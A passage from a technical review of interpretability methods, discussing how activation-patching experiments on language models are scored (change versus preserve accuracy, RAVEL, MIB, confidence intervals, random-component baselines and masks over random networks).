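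Group D remains unexplained. Prakash and colleagues named its heads "Structure Readers" because the heads mostly attend to words in their own part of the sentence, but said they could not establish the heads' function. Although the group failed all three tests, ablating it lowered the full model's accuracy from 66 to 58 percent. The heads presumably carry something that none of the tests was built to detect, and a list of rival explanations should always allow for that possibility.

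"Position" can mean several things, such as a count of words from the start, a count of boxes, or a distance from the end. Prakash and colleagues wrote eleven more tests to find out which the position-carrying heads of group B use. The heads scored between 16 and 38 percent on these tests, where guessing among seven objects would give about 14 percent. In one test, the source prompt had an extra box at the start, so the object was fifth instead of fourth. The target was the fourth object in the base list, which is right only if the model ignores the extra box. The heads produced the target 25 percent of the time, compared with 35 percent when the added text contained no box.

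Prakash and colleagues speculated that the model numbers the boxes from the start, which fits the drop. Their idea predicts that the patched model would name the *fifth* object, so counting how often it did would have tested the idea directly.

### Letting the rivals compete

The position test has a subtler weakness, which is that its two prompts share no labels or objects. A head carrying the label "Box C" or a pointer to the computer would have nothing to match in the base prompt. Of these signals, only position could still lead to an object in the base list. A high score therefore shows that the model can use position, but not how much it relies on position when other signals are available.

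Gur-Arieh, Geva and Geiger (2025), in *Mixing Mechanisms*, built pairs in which every signal has something to retrieve. In their base prompt Ann loves ale, Joe loves jam, Pete loves pie and Tim loves tea, and the question is what Tim loves. In the source prompt Joe loves ale, Ann loves pie, Pete loves jam and Tim loves tea, and the question is what Ann loves. They patched the whole activation of the residual stream at the last token, at the layer just before the model retrieves the answer. What happens next depends on what that activation holds:

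| Signal in the patched activation | Predicted answer |
|---|---|
| position (second in the list) | jam |
| the name in the question (Ann) | ale |
| a pointer to the answer (pie) | pie |
| none | tea |

They found that nine models, with 2 to 72 billion parameters, mix all three signals. Position works well at the start and end of a list, but in the middle of a list of twenty it accounted for only about 20 percent of the behavior of the small Gemma model they studied most closely. A formula based on position alone matched that model's answer probabilities with an average similarity of 0.44 (1 is a perfect match), worse than the 0.50 from assuming that every answer is equally likely. A formula with all three signals reached 0.95. So the 2024 conclusion seems to have been right about one of the signals but incomplete as an account of how models track entities, particularly in longer lists.

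The design could not distinguish a pointer to pie from the finished answer "pie", because "pie" is also the source prompt's answer and both explanations predict the same output. To separate them, Gur-Arieh and colleagues changed the source prompt so that Ann loves cod, which appears nowhere in the base prompt. A finished answer should still make the model say "cod", but a pointer would have nothing in the base prompt to refer to. When they patched at the usual layer, the model did not say "cod".

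That could also have happened if the model suppresses foods that the prompt doesn't mention. They therefore repeated the patch one layer later, after the model has retrieved the answer, and this time the model said "cod". The second result rules out suppression, which leaves the pointer as the better explanation of the first. In the arithmetic example, an answer carrier and a set that carries everything needed to compute the answer also both predict 5. Separating them would require a similar change to the base prompt, one that leaves the rest of the model unable to use the inputs.

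### Scoring a hypothesis written as a program

With more than a few variables, it becomes tedious to work out targets by hand. Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025), in *MIB*, a benchmark for comparing interpretability methods, have a small program do it. The program solves the task in named steps, and each step sets a variable. To obtain the target for a pair, they run the program on the base prompt while forcing one variable to the value it has on the source prompt. They then run the language model on the base prompt with the matching part of its activation copied from the source. The score is:

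interchange intervention accuracy = pairs on which the model's output matches the program's ÷ all pairs

This is the same idea as a set of triples with targets, except that the program determines which pairs should change the answer, which should preserve it and which should give a third answer. Examples that the unpatched model gets wrong are discarded first, so the model's own mistakes don't lower a method's score.

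In one multiple-choice task, the base prompt states that salmon meat is pink, asks for its color, and offers A gray, B black, C white and D pink. In one source prompt, the options are E gray, Z black, F pink and L white. If the patched activation carries the *position* of the right option (third), the model should answer C. If it carries the *letter*, the model should answer F. The answer should stay D if the patch has no effect or carries only the color pink, which is the same in both prompts.

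The published scores for this task also include less useful pairs, which change only the position or only the letters. If only the position changes, position and letter predict the same answer. If only the letters change, an inert patch passes the test for position. An inert patch and a pure letter carrier would therefore each score about 33 percent on the position variable.

Mueller and colleagues compare several ways of choosing what to patch. Their learned mask derives from the 2023 method, but it selects individual numbers rather than whole heads and MLPs. The numbers come from one residual-stream activation vector, at one layer and token. The learned subspace comes from distributed alignment search, which learns new directions in that vector and patches only the part along them. "Full vector" means patching the entire vector, which is the patch-everything check at that location. The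 figures are average accuracies over layers, in percent, with the best layer in brackets.

| Variable | Model | Full vector | Learned mask | Learned subspace |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer letter | Llama-3.1 8B | 77 (100) | 86 (100) | 94 (100) |
| Answer position | Llama-3.1 8B | 46 (68) | 66 (73) | 77 (91) |
| Answer position | Gemma-2 2B | 44 (77) | 63 (84) | 77 (93) |
| Country of a city | Llama-3.1 8B | 47 (53) | 53 (59) | 58 (64) |
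| Carry digit | Llama-3.1 8B | 35 (45) | 47 (58) | 54 (65) |
| Carry digit | Gemma-2 2B | 29 (35) | 33 (43) | 31 (35) |

The perfect scores for the answer letter are the least impressive in the table. The target is the source prompt's answer, and Mueller and colleagues note that patching the full vector at the last token of the last layer necessarily produces it. Answer position is a better test of method, and there the learned subspace beats the learned mask by 11 to 14 points on average. Models' variables don't seem to line up neatly with the individual numbers in a vector. But the subspace method can also construct directions that suit the hypothesis, so some of its lead may come from that flexibility.

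The country scores come from a task about cities, where half the base prompts ask for the variable under test and half ask for something else. Suppose the base prompt asks which continent Paris is on and the source prompt is about Tokyo. Patching the country should leave the answer "Europe" unchanged, even though it replaces France with Japan, which makes this a much better preserve test than one in which the component stays the same. Patching everything fails because it changes the answer to "Asia". Since the prompts are evenly split, patching everything and patching nothing both score about half. The full-vector average of 47 is close to that, and the learned mask's 53 is only slightly better.

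One other task, the Mary and John sentences on GPT-2 small, also uses whole heads. Mueller and colleagues looked at four heads that lower the score of the repeated name, and asked whether they carry the name or its position in the sentence. The two explanations predict different margins between the names, not different words. According to a formula fitted to the patching results, the right name leads by 2.82 logits normally and by 1.29 if the patch reverses the name signal, but trails by 1.19 if the patch reverses the position signal.

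The best division by whole heads assigned position to three heads and the name to the fourth, with mean squared errors of 2.45 and 2.82. Masks within the heads lowered the errors to 2.22 and 2.35, and subspaces lowered them to 2.20 and 2.08. Even the lowest error means a typical miss of about 1.4 logits on a single example, which is nearly as large as the whole effect of reversing the name, though the position signal is much easier to detect.

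### The missing carry

The weakest results concern the carry in two-digit addition, the 1 that moves to the tens column when the last digits add up to ten or more. Half the prompt pairs change the carry while holding most of the sum fixed. For example, the base is 17 + 75 (92) and the source is 11 + 71 (82). Removing the carry from the base gives 82, which is also the source's answer, so a patch that transfers the whole answer or only its tens digit also passes.

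The other half are random pairs, such as 17 + 25 (42) with 30 + 47 (77). On these the rivals come apart:

| The patch carries | 17 + 75, patched from 11 + 71 | 17 + 25, patched from 30 + 47 |
|---|---|---|
| the carry | 82 | 32 |
| the tens digit of the answer | 82 | 72 |
| the finished answer | 82 | 77 |
| nothing | 92 | 42 |

The subspace method appeared to find the carry in Llama's middle layers when tested on the first kind of pair, but it failed completely on random pairs. Mueller and colleagues concluded that it had probably found the tens digit of the answer instead. A researcher who had used only the first kind of pair would have reported a carry variable.

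The averaged scores also need to be compared with baselines. An answer carrier would pass nearly all the first kind of pair and almost none of the random pairs, for an average of about 50 percent. A patch with no effect would fail the first kind and pass only the random pairs that leave the carry unchanged, about half of them, for an average of about 25 percent. Against those baselines, Llama's best score of 65 is weak evidence of a carry at most, and Mueller and colleagues judge Gemma to be at chance. The models may not use a carry at all, or they may represent it in a form that these methods can't isolate.

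A later competition on the same benchmark didn't settle the matter. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025) reports that one team improved on the subspace method by adding non-linear steps to its training. On the city task with Llama, the average score for the country variable rose from 58 to 70. On the carry, the team's simpler variant averaged 53 and scored 65 at its best layer, no better than before. The team entered no carry score for its more flexible variant.

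Arad and colleagues also warn that non-linear methods are expressive enough to find almost any variable, including ones the model doesn't have. Lepori and colleagues had similarly found, in a small model trained on two arithmetic tasks, that non-linear classifiers could detect a variable irrelevant to the task being tested, while linear classifiers and their own learned masks found no sign of it.

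## Weighing output-changing accuracy against output-preserving accuracy

Neither output-changing nor output-preserving accuracy means much without the other, because a mask that selects no components passes nearly every output-preserving test, and a mask that selects all of them passes nearly every simple output-changing test.

In the variable-binding study, LLaMA-13B with nothing patched scored 18 percent on change tests and 91 percent on preserve tests. Davies and colleagues did not report a run with all 1,640 components patched, but we can estimate its results. They patched only at the final token, which is the same in both prompts, so patching every component there would recreate the source run's final vector and therefore its answer. Change accuracy would equal the model's ordinary accuracy, about 91 percent. Preserve accuracy would be the rate at which the two prompts' answers share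 a first digit, perhaps 11 percent.

The change-only mask was trained on Value Dependence alone, and the two-test mask was trained on both desiderata. The change-only mask scored 93 and 11, so judging by these two numbers, its ten components are no more selective than the whole model.

### Mean, harmonic mean and minimum

There are several ways to turn two accuracies into one score. The harmonic mean, which is pulled towards the smaller number, is:

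harmonic mean = 2 × change × preserve ÷ (change + preserve)

| Mask | Change | Preserve | Mean | Harmonic mean | Minimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing patched | 18 | 91 | 54.5 | 30 | 18 |
| Change-only mask | 93 | 11 | 52 | 20 | 11 |
| Two-test mask | 84 | 82 | 83 | 83 | 82 |

The two-test mask comes first on all three, but each score has its own blind spot.

A mask that does nothing has a mean score above 50. A mask that scored 53 on both tests would have about the same mean, although it would behave quite differently from either trivial mask. A mean near 50 therefore gives almost no information about a mask, and readers who see only the mean may take it for a half success.

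The harmonic mean is useful because it penalizes lopsided masks. However, it scores the unpatched model ten points above the change-only mask, and that gap is meaningless. It comes from the difference between their low scores, 18 and 11 percent, which are both probably due to chance matches between first digits.

The minimum of the two accuracies ignores the higher one, so it gives 84/82 and 100/82 the same score. It also tends to be too low when there are few tests, because it takes the lower of two noisy estimates. If both true accuracies were 83 percent and each was estimated from 45 tests, the minimum would average about 80 percent.

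### Correcting for the trivial masks

A simple correction is to subtract the unpatched model's scores from each mask's. The two-test mask then gains 66 points of change accuracy and loses 9 points of preserve accuracy. The change-only mask gains 75 and loses 80, so its plain mean is slightly lower than the unpatched model's.

With a patch-everything run as well, we can put both accuracies on a scale from 0 to 100:

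corrected change = (change − change with nothing patched) ÷ (change with everything patched − change with nothing patched)

corrected preserve = (preserve − preserve with everything patched) ÷ (preserve with nothing patched − preserve with everything patched)

Patching nothing now scores 0 and 100, and patching everything scores 100 and 0. Both have a mean of 50 and a minimum of 0. If we use the estimates of 91 and 11 percent for the missing run, the two-test mask scores about 90 and 89. The correction barely changes the ranking here, but it matters when we compare studies, because a preserve accuracy of 82 is good for a model that scores 85 without patching and poor for one that scores 99.

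### When the weights matter

The plain mean gives the two accuracies equal weight, which is a choice like any other. In general:

weighted score = w × change + (1 − w) × preserve

If w is the weight on change accuracy, the two-test mask beats the unpatched model when 66 × w > 9 × (1 − w), or w > 0.12. It beats the change-only mask when 71 × (1 − w) > 9 × w, or w below about 0.89. It ranks first for any weight between these two values, so preferring it doesn't require a case for equal weights.

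The results are even clearer for multiplication, where the two-test mask scored 84 on output-changing accuracy and 91 on output-preserving accuracy. The change-only mask scored 82 and 13, so the two-test mask has the higher weighted average at every weighting. Its average is also higher than that of the unpatched model, which scored 11 and 93, unless output-changing accuracy gets less than 3 percent of the weight.

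We recommend this calculation whenever neither of two masks is better on both tests. If the preferred mask wins only for weights between, say, 0.45 and 0.55, the ranking depends mainly on the choice of weights.

A researcher can also weight the two accuracies without noticing. A single accuracy over a pool of tests is a weighted mean in which w is the share of change tests. In a pool of 900 change tests and 100 preserve tests, the change-only mask would get 84.8 percent and the two-test mask 83.8 percent. The worse mask would score higher because the researcher happened to write more change prompts.

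Unequal weights make sense when one kind of error matters more for the claim being made. Someone who wants to edit one fact in a deployed model should put most of the weight on preserve accuracy, since users will ask about the other facts far more often than about the edited one. Someone who wants a first list of candidate components for closer study may put more weight on change accuracy, because later experiments can remove a component that also affects other outputs but may never find one that the list left out. In either case, the researcher should choose the weights before seeing the results.

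If the claim is that a set of components carries the value of x *and* leaves the operation alone, a separate threshold for each accuracy is a better test than any weighted average. Both parts of the claim have to hold, so a high score on one test can't make up for a low score on the other.

### Passing both tests on the same prompt

Suppose each base prompt appears in one change test and one preserve test, with a different source prompt for each. The two-test mask passes 84 percent of the change tests and 82 percent of the preserve tests, but even these separate accuracies don't show how often it passes both tests for the same base prompt.

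The joint rate, meaning the share of prompts on which the mask passes both tests, could be as high as 82 percent if nearly all the failures fall on the same prompts, or as low as 66 percent (84 + 82 − 100) if no prompt fails both tests. If failures on the two tests were independent, it would be 69 percent. The published numbers are consistent with any of these rates. We also can't determine from them whether the study used the same base prompts in both tests, so a joint rate may not exist for this mask.

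At the high end of that range, 82 percent, the mask fails both tests on about one prompt in six. The model may solve those prompts another way, or may not solve them at all. At the low end, 66 percent, the mask fails one test on about a third of the prompts but passes at least one on every prompt.

The joint rate can also partly replace a third-answer test, because it distinguishes the two mixed sets from the previous section that both score 50 percent on each simple test. The set that carries the answer on half the prompts and does nothing on the rest never passes both tests on the same prompt, so its joint rate is 0. The set that switches between carrying the value of x and carrying the operation passes both tests whenever it carries x, so its joint rate is 50 percent.

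The joint rate is low by construction for the trivial masks. The bounds are 9 to 18 percent for the unpatched model and 4 to 11 percent for the change-only mask, and any joint success would require some coincidence.

Joint scoring has precedent. In *Bucketing the Good Apples*, Li, Tan and colleagues (2026) count a pair of inputs as consistent only if patching every variable in the hypothesis, one at a time, gives the predicted output in both directions, from the first input to the second and back. They then look for groups of inputs in which nearly all pairs are consistent.

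In one experiment, researchers trained GPT-2 small to compute "(A and B) or C" and looked for a location that holds the final answer. One location had an accuracy of about 78 percent. When they sorted the inputs, the hypothesis held on those where "A and B" is false. The final answer on those inputs is simply C, so a component that tracks only C looks the same as one that holds the answer. The 78 percent figure alone would not have shown that the failures had a single cause.

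It is good practice to give every base prompt both kinds of source prompt and to report the joint rate next to the two accuracies. This requires no extra runs. Publishing the results for individual prompts also lets readers look for patterns like the one above.

### What 45 or 90 tests can establish

Davies and colleagues describe "90/90 train/test examples", which could mean 90 test examples of each kind, or 45 of each if they split the 90 evenly.

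The published accuracies make 45 tests of each kind look much more likely than 90, though they don't prove it. Each of the twelve accuracies in the table matches a multiple of 1/45 rounded to the nearest percent. For example, 84 percent is 38 out of 45, 82 percent is 37, and 93 percent is 42. With 90 tests of each kind, all twelve counts would have to be even. If odd and even counts were equally likely and the figures were independent, that would happen about once in 4,000 times.

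The usual formula for a margin of error is p ± 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n), where p is the accuracy and n the number of tests. It works badly here. For 42 successes out of 45 it gives a range of 86 to 101 percent. *Computer Use at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice* (2026) points out that it also shrinks to zero width when every test passes or every test fails. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) warns against it below a few hundred items and recommends Wilson intervals or a simple Bayesian alternative. The Wilson interval is:

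centre = (p + z²/2n) ÷ (1 + z²/n)

half-width = z ÷ (1 + z²/n) × √(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)

For 95 percent confidence, z is 1.96. The Wilson formula moves the centre of the interval a little towards 50 percent, and more when n is small. In an example from *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models* (2026) with 30 items and a score of 0.88, the usual formula gives an interval of 0.76 to 1.00, and the Wilson formula gives 0.72 to 0.96.

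These are the Wilson intervals for the variable-binding results, in percent:

| Mask and test | Accuracy | If 90 tests | If 45 tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing patched, change | 18 | 11–27 | 9–31 |
| Nothing patched, preserve | 91 | 83–95 | 79–96 |
| Change-only mask, change | 93 | 86–97 | 82–98 |
| Change-only mask, preserve | 11 | 6–19 | 5–23 |
| Two-test mask, change | 84 | 76–91 | 71–92 |
| Two-test mask, preserve | 82 | 73–89 | 69–91 |

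The large differences remain even in the worst case. If every figure for 45 tests were at the end of its interval least favorable to the two-test mask, that mask would still have a mean of 70, compared with 63.5 for the unpatched model and 60.5 for the change-only mask. The range of weights at which it wins would shrink to between about 0.40 and 0.63, which still includes equal weights.

The small differences are not reliable. The two-test mask appears to lower preserve accuracy by nine points relative to no patching, but with 45 tests that is 37 successes instead of 41. Both runs presumably used the same tests, so they should be compared only on the tests where their results differ. If there were just four of these, all in favour of the unpatched model, the result would be no more unusual than four tosses of a fair coin all landing the same way, which happens one time in eight. The same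 applies to the nine-point difference in change accuracy between the two masks (38 successes against 42).

Measuring an accuracy near 84 percent to within five points takes about 200 tests, and to within three points takes nearly 600. Running a patched model on a few hundred short prompts now takes little compute, so there is little reason to stop at 45.

The formulas above also assume that the tests are independent. If the same base prompt appears in ten tests, or a pair runs once in each direction, the results tend to rise and fall together and the formulas give too narrow an interval. In *How VLMs Plan What's Next*, Gandikota, Sen Sharma and colleagues (2026) patched attention heads in a model that answers questions about images, using 500 held-out pairs in both directions. To account for the dependence, they drew 500 pairs at random with repeats allowed, keeping the two directions of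 each pair together, and recomputed the accuracy. They did this 2,000 times to get the interval. Their main result of 85.9 percent has a margin of 2.4 points. Treating the two directions as separate tests would have given about 2.2, so the dependence was mild here, though it could be stronger elsewhere.

### Coincidences and mistakes

First-digit scoring in the variable-binding study adds successes that have nothing to do with the mask.

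A model with nothing patched passes a change test with "x = 31, y = 12, x + y =" (43) as the base and "x = 35, y = 12, x + y =" (47) as the source, because both answers start with 4. Similarly, a mask that copies the finished answer passes a preserve test with x = 60 and y = 45, because the sum (105) and the difference (15) both start with 1. With so few tests, the unpatched model's score of 18 percent is not clearly different from the 11 percent that such coincidences would produce.

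First-digit scoring also accepts some wrong answers. If the target is 64, a patched model that answers 61 gets full credit, although it may have copied the value of x only roughly. We can't tell from the table how often this happened.

The researcher can easily fix both problems by dropping pairs whose answers share a first digit and letting the model write out the whole number. If dropping pairs isn't possible, the corrected scores above remove most of the effect of coincidences, but not the effect of wrong later digits.

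The model also sometimes fails without any patch, as LLaMA-13B did on 9 percent of the preserve tests. Such prompts tell us little about a mask, so most later studies keep only prompts that the unpatched model answers correctly. Gandikota and colleagues require a correct answer to both prompts of a pair. They also require each rival explanation to predict a different answer. Li and colleagues also analyze only inputs the model gets right.

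For the two-test mask, the unpatched model answered 41 of 45 tests correctly and the patched model answered 37. If those 37 are all among the 41, the filtered preserve accuracy is 90 percent. But a patch can also turn a wrong answer into a right one by luck. If it did so for all four of the unpatched model's mistakes, the filtered accuracy is 33 out of 41, or 80 percent. The study would have to publish results for each prompt for us to know the exact figure.

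Filtering and distinct answers together give the trivial masks their ideal scores. Patching nothing scores 0 on output-changing accuracy and 100 on output-preserving accuracy, while patching everything scores 100 and 0 if the patch fully recreates the source run. Both masks then have a joint rate of zero, and the scores need no further correction.

Filtering the prompts narrows the claim. If the filter removes 5 percent of them, the claim hardly changes. If it removes half, the result describes how the model handles prompts that are easy for it, so the report should state the share removed. The filter should use only the unpatched model's answers, because dropping prompts on which the patched model gives a strange answer would remove the evidence against the mask.

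### RAVEL, or what happens when the average becomes the score

*RAVEL* (Huang, Wu and colleagues, 2024) is a benchmark based on this pair of accuracies. It covers five kinds of entity (cities, Nobel laureates, verbs, physical objects and occupations), each with four to six attributes. It tests whether a method can find the part of an activation that holds one attribute and no others.

For example, the base prompt is "Paris is in the continent of" and the source prompt is "Tokyo is a large city". If a method has found the continent, patching that part of the activation should make the model say "Asia". The same patch on "People in Paris speak" should leave the answer "French" alone. The benchmark has three scores:

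Cause = share of tests on which the chosen attribute changes to the source entity's value

Isolate = share of tests on which another attribute keeps the base entity's value, averaged over the other attributes

Disentangle = (Cause + Isolate) ÷ 2

Cause is a change accuracy and Isolate (Iso in the paper) is a preserve accuracy. Huang and colleagues tested Llama2-7B, a model from 2023, and patched the residual stream at the last token of the entity's name. As in the benchmark of Mueller and colleagues, the learned mask selects individual numbers within that vector, and the learned subspace selects directions in it. These are the average Disentangle scores, in percent, for entities and for prompt wordings that the method had not seen in training:

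| Method | Trained on | New entities | New wordings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole vector patched | nothing | 40.5 | 39.5 |
| Learned mask | change tests | 52.2 | 49.8 |
| Learned mask | both | 53.7 | 53.9 |
| Learned subspace | change tests | 56.5 | 57.3 |
| Learned subspace | both | 60.1 | 65.6 |

Training on both output-changing and output-preserving tests helps, as it did in the variable-binding study, but masks gain only 1.5 and 4.1 points, compared with 3.6 and 8.3 for subspaces.

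Huang and colleagues' comparison includes a baseline that patches the whole vector but none that patches nothing. They chose entities and prompts on which the model is right 94 to 97 percent of the time, so patching nothing would score about 95 on Isolate and at least 0 on Cause, for a Disentangle score of about 48. That is well above the score for patching the whole vector, and only two points below the change-only mask's score on new wordings.

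The separate scores show what the average covers up. These are the results for new entities of two kinds:

| Method | Cities: Cause | Cities: Isolate | Cities: average | Verbs: Cause | Verbs: Isolate | Verbs: average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mask, change tests | 61.0 | 52.6 | 56.8 | 71.2 | 15.7 | 43.4 |
| Mask, both | 59.9 | 63.8 | 61.8 | 49.1 | 45.1 | 47.1 |
| Subspace, change tests | 73.0 | 51.3 | 62.1 | 52.3 | 51.3 | 51.8 |
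| Subspace, both | 57.1 | 89.8 | 73.4 | 8.8 | 90.2 | 49.5 |

On cities, the subspace trained on both tests loses 16 points on Cause, the output-changing test, and gains 38 on Isolate, the output-preserving test. This improves the weighted average unless Cause has more than about 70 percent of the weight. On verbs, the same method changes the intended attribute only 9 percent of the time. It does almost nothing, but its two scores still average 49.5, more than either mask's. The harmonic mean would give it 16, compared with 52 for the subspace trained only on Cause.

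Averaging over attributes adds to the problem. For Nobel laureates, the change-only mask averages 57.8, compared with 52.3 for the mask trained on both. But the change-only mask scores 0.3 on Cause and 98.6 on Isolate for birth year, and 0.7 and 91.8 for award year. For each attribute, Huang and colleagues list the pair of scores with the highest sum, and when an attribute is hard to change without disturbing the others, that pair may belong to a mask that changes nothing. Three of the five attributes average below 50. Gender, the easy one, averages 82, and without it the overall average would fall from 57.8 to 51.7. Reporting the number of attributes on which a method clears a threshold on *both* scores would have been more informative.

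Huang and colleagues also give two accounts of how they chose the layer. In the main text, they say they tried every layer and reported the highest score on the test data. In an appendix, they say they tuned settings on separate development data and used layer 16 for cities and layer 7 for the rest. If the main text is right, the scores are somewhat too high, because the best of 32 layers scores highest partly by luck. The benchmark has thousands of tests, so the effect is probably under a percentage point, but it would be much larger in a small study. If 32 layers all had a true accuracy of 83 percent and a researcher picked the best on 45 tests, the reported figure would average about 93 percent.

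Both scores also depend on the size of the patched part. Huang and colleagues varied it from about 1 percent of the available dimensions to about half. Larger parts generally raised Cause and lowered Isolate, as we would expect when a patch moves from one trivial solution towards the other. A single pair of scores is therefore one point on a curve. Two methods can score differently only because one used a stricter sparsity penalty, so a fair comparison uses several sizes or the same size for both. The subspace trained on both tests did well with only 4 percent of the dimensions, which is better evidence for it than its average score.

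Finally, a perfect score may be impossible whatever the method. If a patch makes the model treat Paris as a city in Japan, it's unclear whether the model should still place Paris in Europe, but Isolate requires it to. In the experiments, patching the features for a city's country also tended to change its language with all five supervised methods. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that some attributes may not be separable in the model. A preserve test should use a property that doesn't follow from the one being changed, such as the operation when the patch changes the value of x.

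### How later work uses the score

*SAEBench* (Karvonen, Rager and colleagues, 2025) uses the RAVEL average to compare sparse autoencoders. Like the Gemma work described earlier, it learns a mask over an autoencoder's features. It trains the mask on 7,000 examples, half of each kind, and tests it on 3,000 others. It uses only three attributes each for cities and Nobel laureates, leaving out birth year and award year, so its scores aren't comparable with RAVEL's. As an upper reference point, it trains a subspace and a mask together, which scores 0.87.

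Karvonen and colleagues warn against combining their eight metrics into one number, because the weights would be arbitrary and could obscure trade-offs. The same objection applies to the average used in the RAVEL score.

*Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (Chanin, 2026) shows how much the average of Cause and Isolate can hide. Chanin ran the SAEBench version five times on the same autoencoder with different random seeds. The average had a mean of 0.706 and a standard deviation of only 0.001, while Cause had a standard deviation of 0.019. Isolate must therefore have moved by nearly the same amount as Cause in the opposite direction. Each run apparently stopped at a different point on the trade-off between the two, and moving along that trade-off barely changes the average.

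So the average varies little between runs. Chanin estimates that two single runs are distinguishable if they differ by at least 0.004 on the average, but on Cause they must differ by at least 0.075. Showing that one method *changes* attributes better than another therefore requires several runs.

*Inference and learning in sparse autoencoders as natural gradient flow* (2026) reports the scores more usefully. For one of its autoencoders, the average is 0.717 (with a spread of 0.009 over five training runs), Cause is 0.698 (0.018) and Isolate is 0.736 (0.021). Here too, the average varies less than it would if the two scores varied independently.

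A repeatable score can still fail to measure what we want. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) built autoencoders whose feature directions could not move far from random starting values. These scored 0.73 on the RAVEL average, against 0.72 for normal autoencoders. Autoencoders with directions fixed completely at random still scored 0.57 to 0.62. The mask selects from tens of thousands of features, so a combination of nearly random ones can edit the model as well as learned ones can. A score of 0.72 is therefore not good evidence for the learned features on its own.

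### Random components from the same layers

The equivalent baseline for a component mask is a random set of components. Patching any ten components disturbs the model somewhat, and some layers matter more than others. If ten random components from the same layers did as well as the selected ten, the search would have found only a sensitive part of the network.

*Causal Localization of Evidence Effects in Transformers* (2026) compares the selected heads with random sets that have the same number of heads in each layer. If the selected set has two heads in layer 10, one in layer 15 and one in layer 19, so does each random set. The study draws 120 random sets per seed, and it selects heads on one batch of prompts and evaluates them on another. If none of the 120 sets matches the selected set's result, the probability of that happening by chance is at most about 1 in 121.

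Gandikota and colleagues report a strong result of this kind. They give Qwen3-VL-8B a strip of four panels, each with a letter inside a shape, and ask questions such as "What is the letter inside the star?" In the source run, the star might be in the third panel, while the base run asks about a different shape in another image. If the patched heads carry the *location* of the answer, the base run should produce the letter in the third panel of its own image, which is not the normal answer to either prompt.

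They scored all 1,152 heads one at a time on 200 pairs, used another 100 pairs to decide how many to patch together, and tested the chosen 16 on 500 new pairs. Patching these 16 heads produced the predicted letter in 85.9 percent of cases. When each was replaced with a random unselected head from the same layer, the rate was at most 0.1 percent, so the result can't be explained by patching just any 16 heads in those layers.

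The size of the gap depends partly on the test. Because the target is a third answer, neither trivial mask passes, and a random set of components is very unlikely to produce that answer by chance. Random components would score well on a simple preserve test, since most of them have little effect on the answer. The comparison should therefore use change accuracy, the joint rate or a third-answer test, and never preserve accuracy alone.

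For the two-test mask of 2023, a matched control would draw one head from each of layers 11, 17 and 19 and two from each of layers 12, 15 and 18. MLP 27 has no match, because a layer has only one MLP. The best solution is probably to keep MLP 27 in every random set, so that the comparison measures what the nine heads add, and also to test MLP 27 alone. We expect the random sets to score near 18 and 91, but nobody has reported the experiment.

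*In-Context Learning Amplifies a Latent Symbolic Circuit* (2026) uses two controls. The first patches random heads from outside the circuit, to control for the patch's location. The second patches the circuit's heads from a source prompt that follows the same rule but contains different random tokens, to control for the patch's content. Any effect that remains under the second control must come from information that doesn't depend on the particular tokens. The study attributes an effect to the circuit only if patching from the properly matched source prompt has a larger effect than both controls.

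Beating random components is still an easy test. The late MLPs of the change-only mask would very likely pass it on change accuracy because, unlike random heads, they carry the answer. The mask also has an advantage over random sets because gradient descent tuned it to its training prompts. Testing on new prompts removes part of that advantage. A stricter control would run the same search on training pairs with scrambled targets, then test the resulting mask on the real ones. If that mask did nearly as well, most of the score would come from the search procedure and the choice of layers, and little from the hypothesis about what the components carry.

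## Whether the search would find the same components again

Learning a mask is a kind of training, even though the language model's weights stay fixed. This training can succeed without revealing anything about what the model had already learned, and a second run can succeed with different components.

### Masks over untrained networks

In *What's Hidden in a Randomly Weighted Neural Network?*, Ramanujan, Wortsman and colleagues (2019) gave each weight in a randomly initialized image classifier a score and trained only the scores. They kept the 30 percent of weights with the highest scores in each layer, at their original random values, and set the others to zero. With their best mask, a Wide ResNet-50 classified 73.3 percent of ImageNet photographs correctly. ResNet-34, a smaller network with about as many weights as the mask kept, reaches the same accuracy after ordinary training.

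This is possible because there are so many masks to choose from. If a random selection of weights has a tiny probability q of solving the task, and there are S possible selections, the chance that none of them works is roughly (1 − q)^S. S grows so quickly with the network's width that this chance soon approaches zero. On a smaller image dataset, Ramanujan and colleagues got the best results when they kept between 30 and 70 percent of the weights, where the number of possible selections is largest.

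Shen, Yao and colleagues (2021), in *What's Hidden in a One-layer Randomly Weighted Transformer?*, did the same for translation. They repeated one random layer at every depth of a transformer, with a different mask at each depth. On a German-to-English task, the masked network scored 29.45 on BLEU, a measure of similarity to reference translations, compared with 34.66 for a trained model. A network twice as wide reached 34.14, but its word vectors were trained.

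Both groups measured performance on examples outside the training data, so a held-out test can't detect a mask that has assembled a working solution out of parts that had no such role before. It does detect a mask that has merely memorised its training prompts.

Repeating the mask search on randomly initialised networks can show whether the search would produce similar results without training. In *Break It Down*, Lepori, Serre and Pavlick (2023) trained networks to find the odd one out among four images or sentences, using rules with two conditions (for example, one shape is inside another *and* touches it). They learned a mask over the weights for one condition, then checked whether the selected weights handled that condition better than the other, and whether removing them had the opposite effect. When they repeated the procedure on randomly initialised networks, three of their sets of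 results were not significantly different from the random ones. The other sets were significantly different, so in those cases training had evidently done something that the mask search could not do by itself.

### How much freedom ten components give

Choosing 30 percent of Wide ResNet-50's 69 million weights takes about 61 million bits, where one bit is one yes-or-no choice. Choosing ten of LLaMA-13B's 1,640 components, as Davies and colleagues did, takes about 85 bits. Components are also much less flexible than weights, because a mask over weights can make a new attention head from pieces of an old one, while a component mask has to use each head as it was trained.

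However, 85 bits is almost as large as the number of training examples, 90. If each mask passed or failed each example at random, we would expect at least one of the possible ten-component masks to pass 89 of the 90. Real components don't behave randomly, and gradient descent doesn't try every mask, but the calculation shows why accuracy on the training examples is weak evidence for a mask.

A component mask also has an easier task than a mask over random weights. It only selects which of the source prompt's activations to copy, and those come from a complete run of the model, so the mask does not need to compute an answer.

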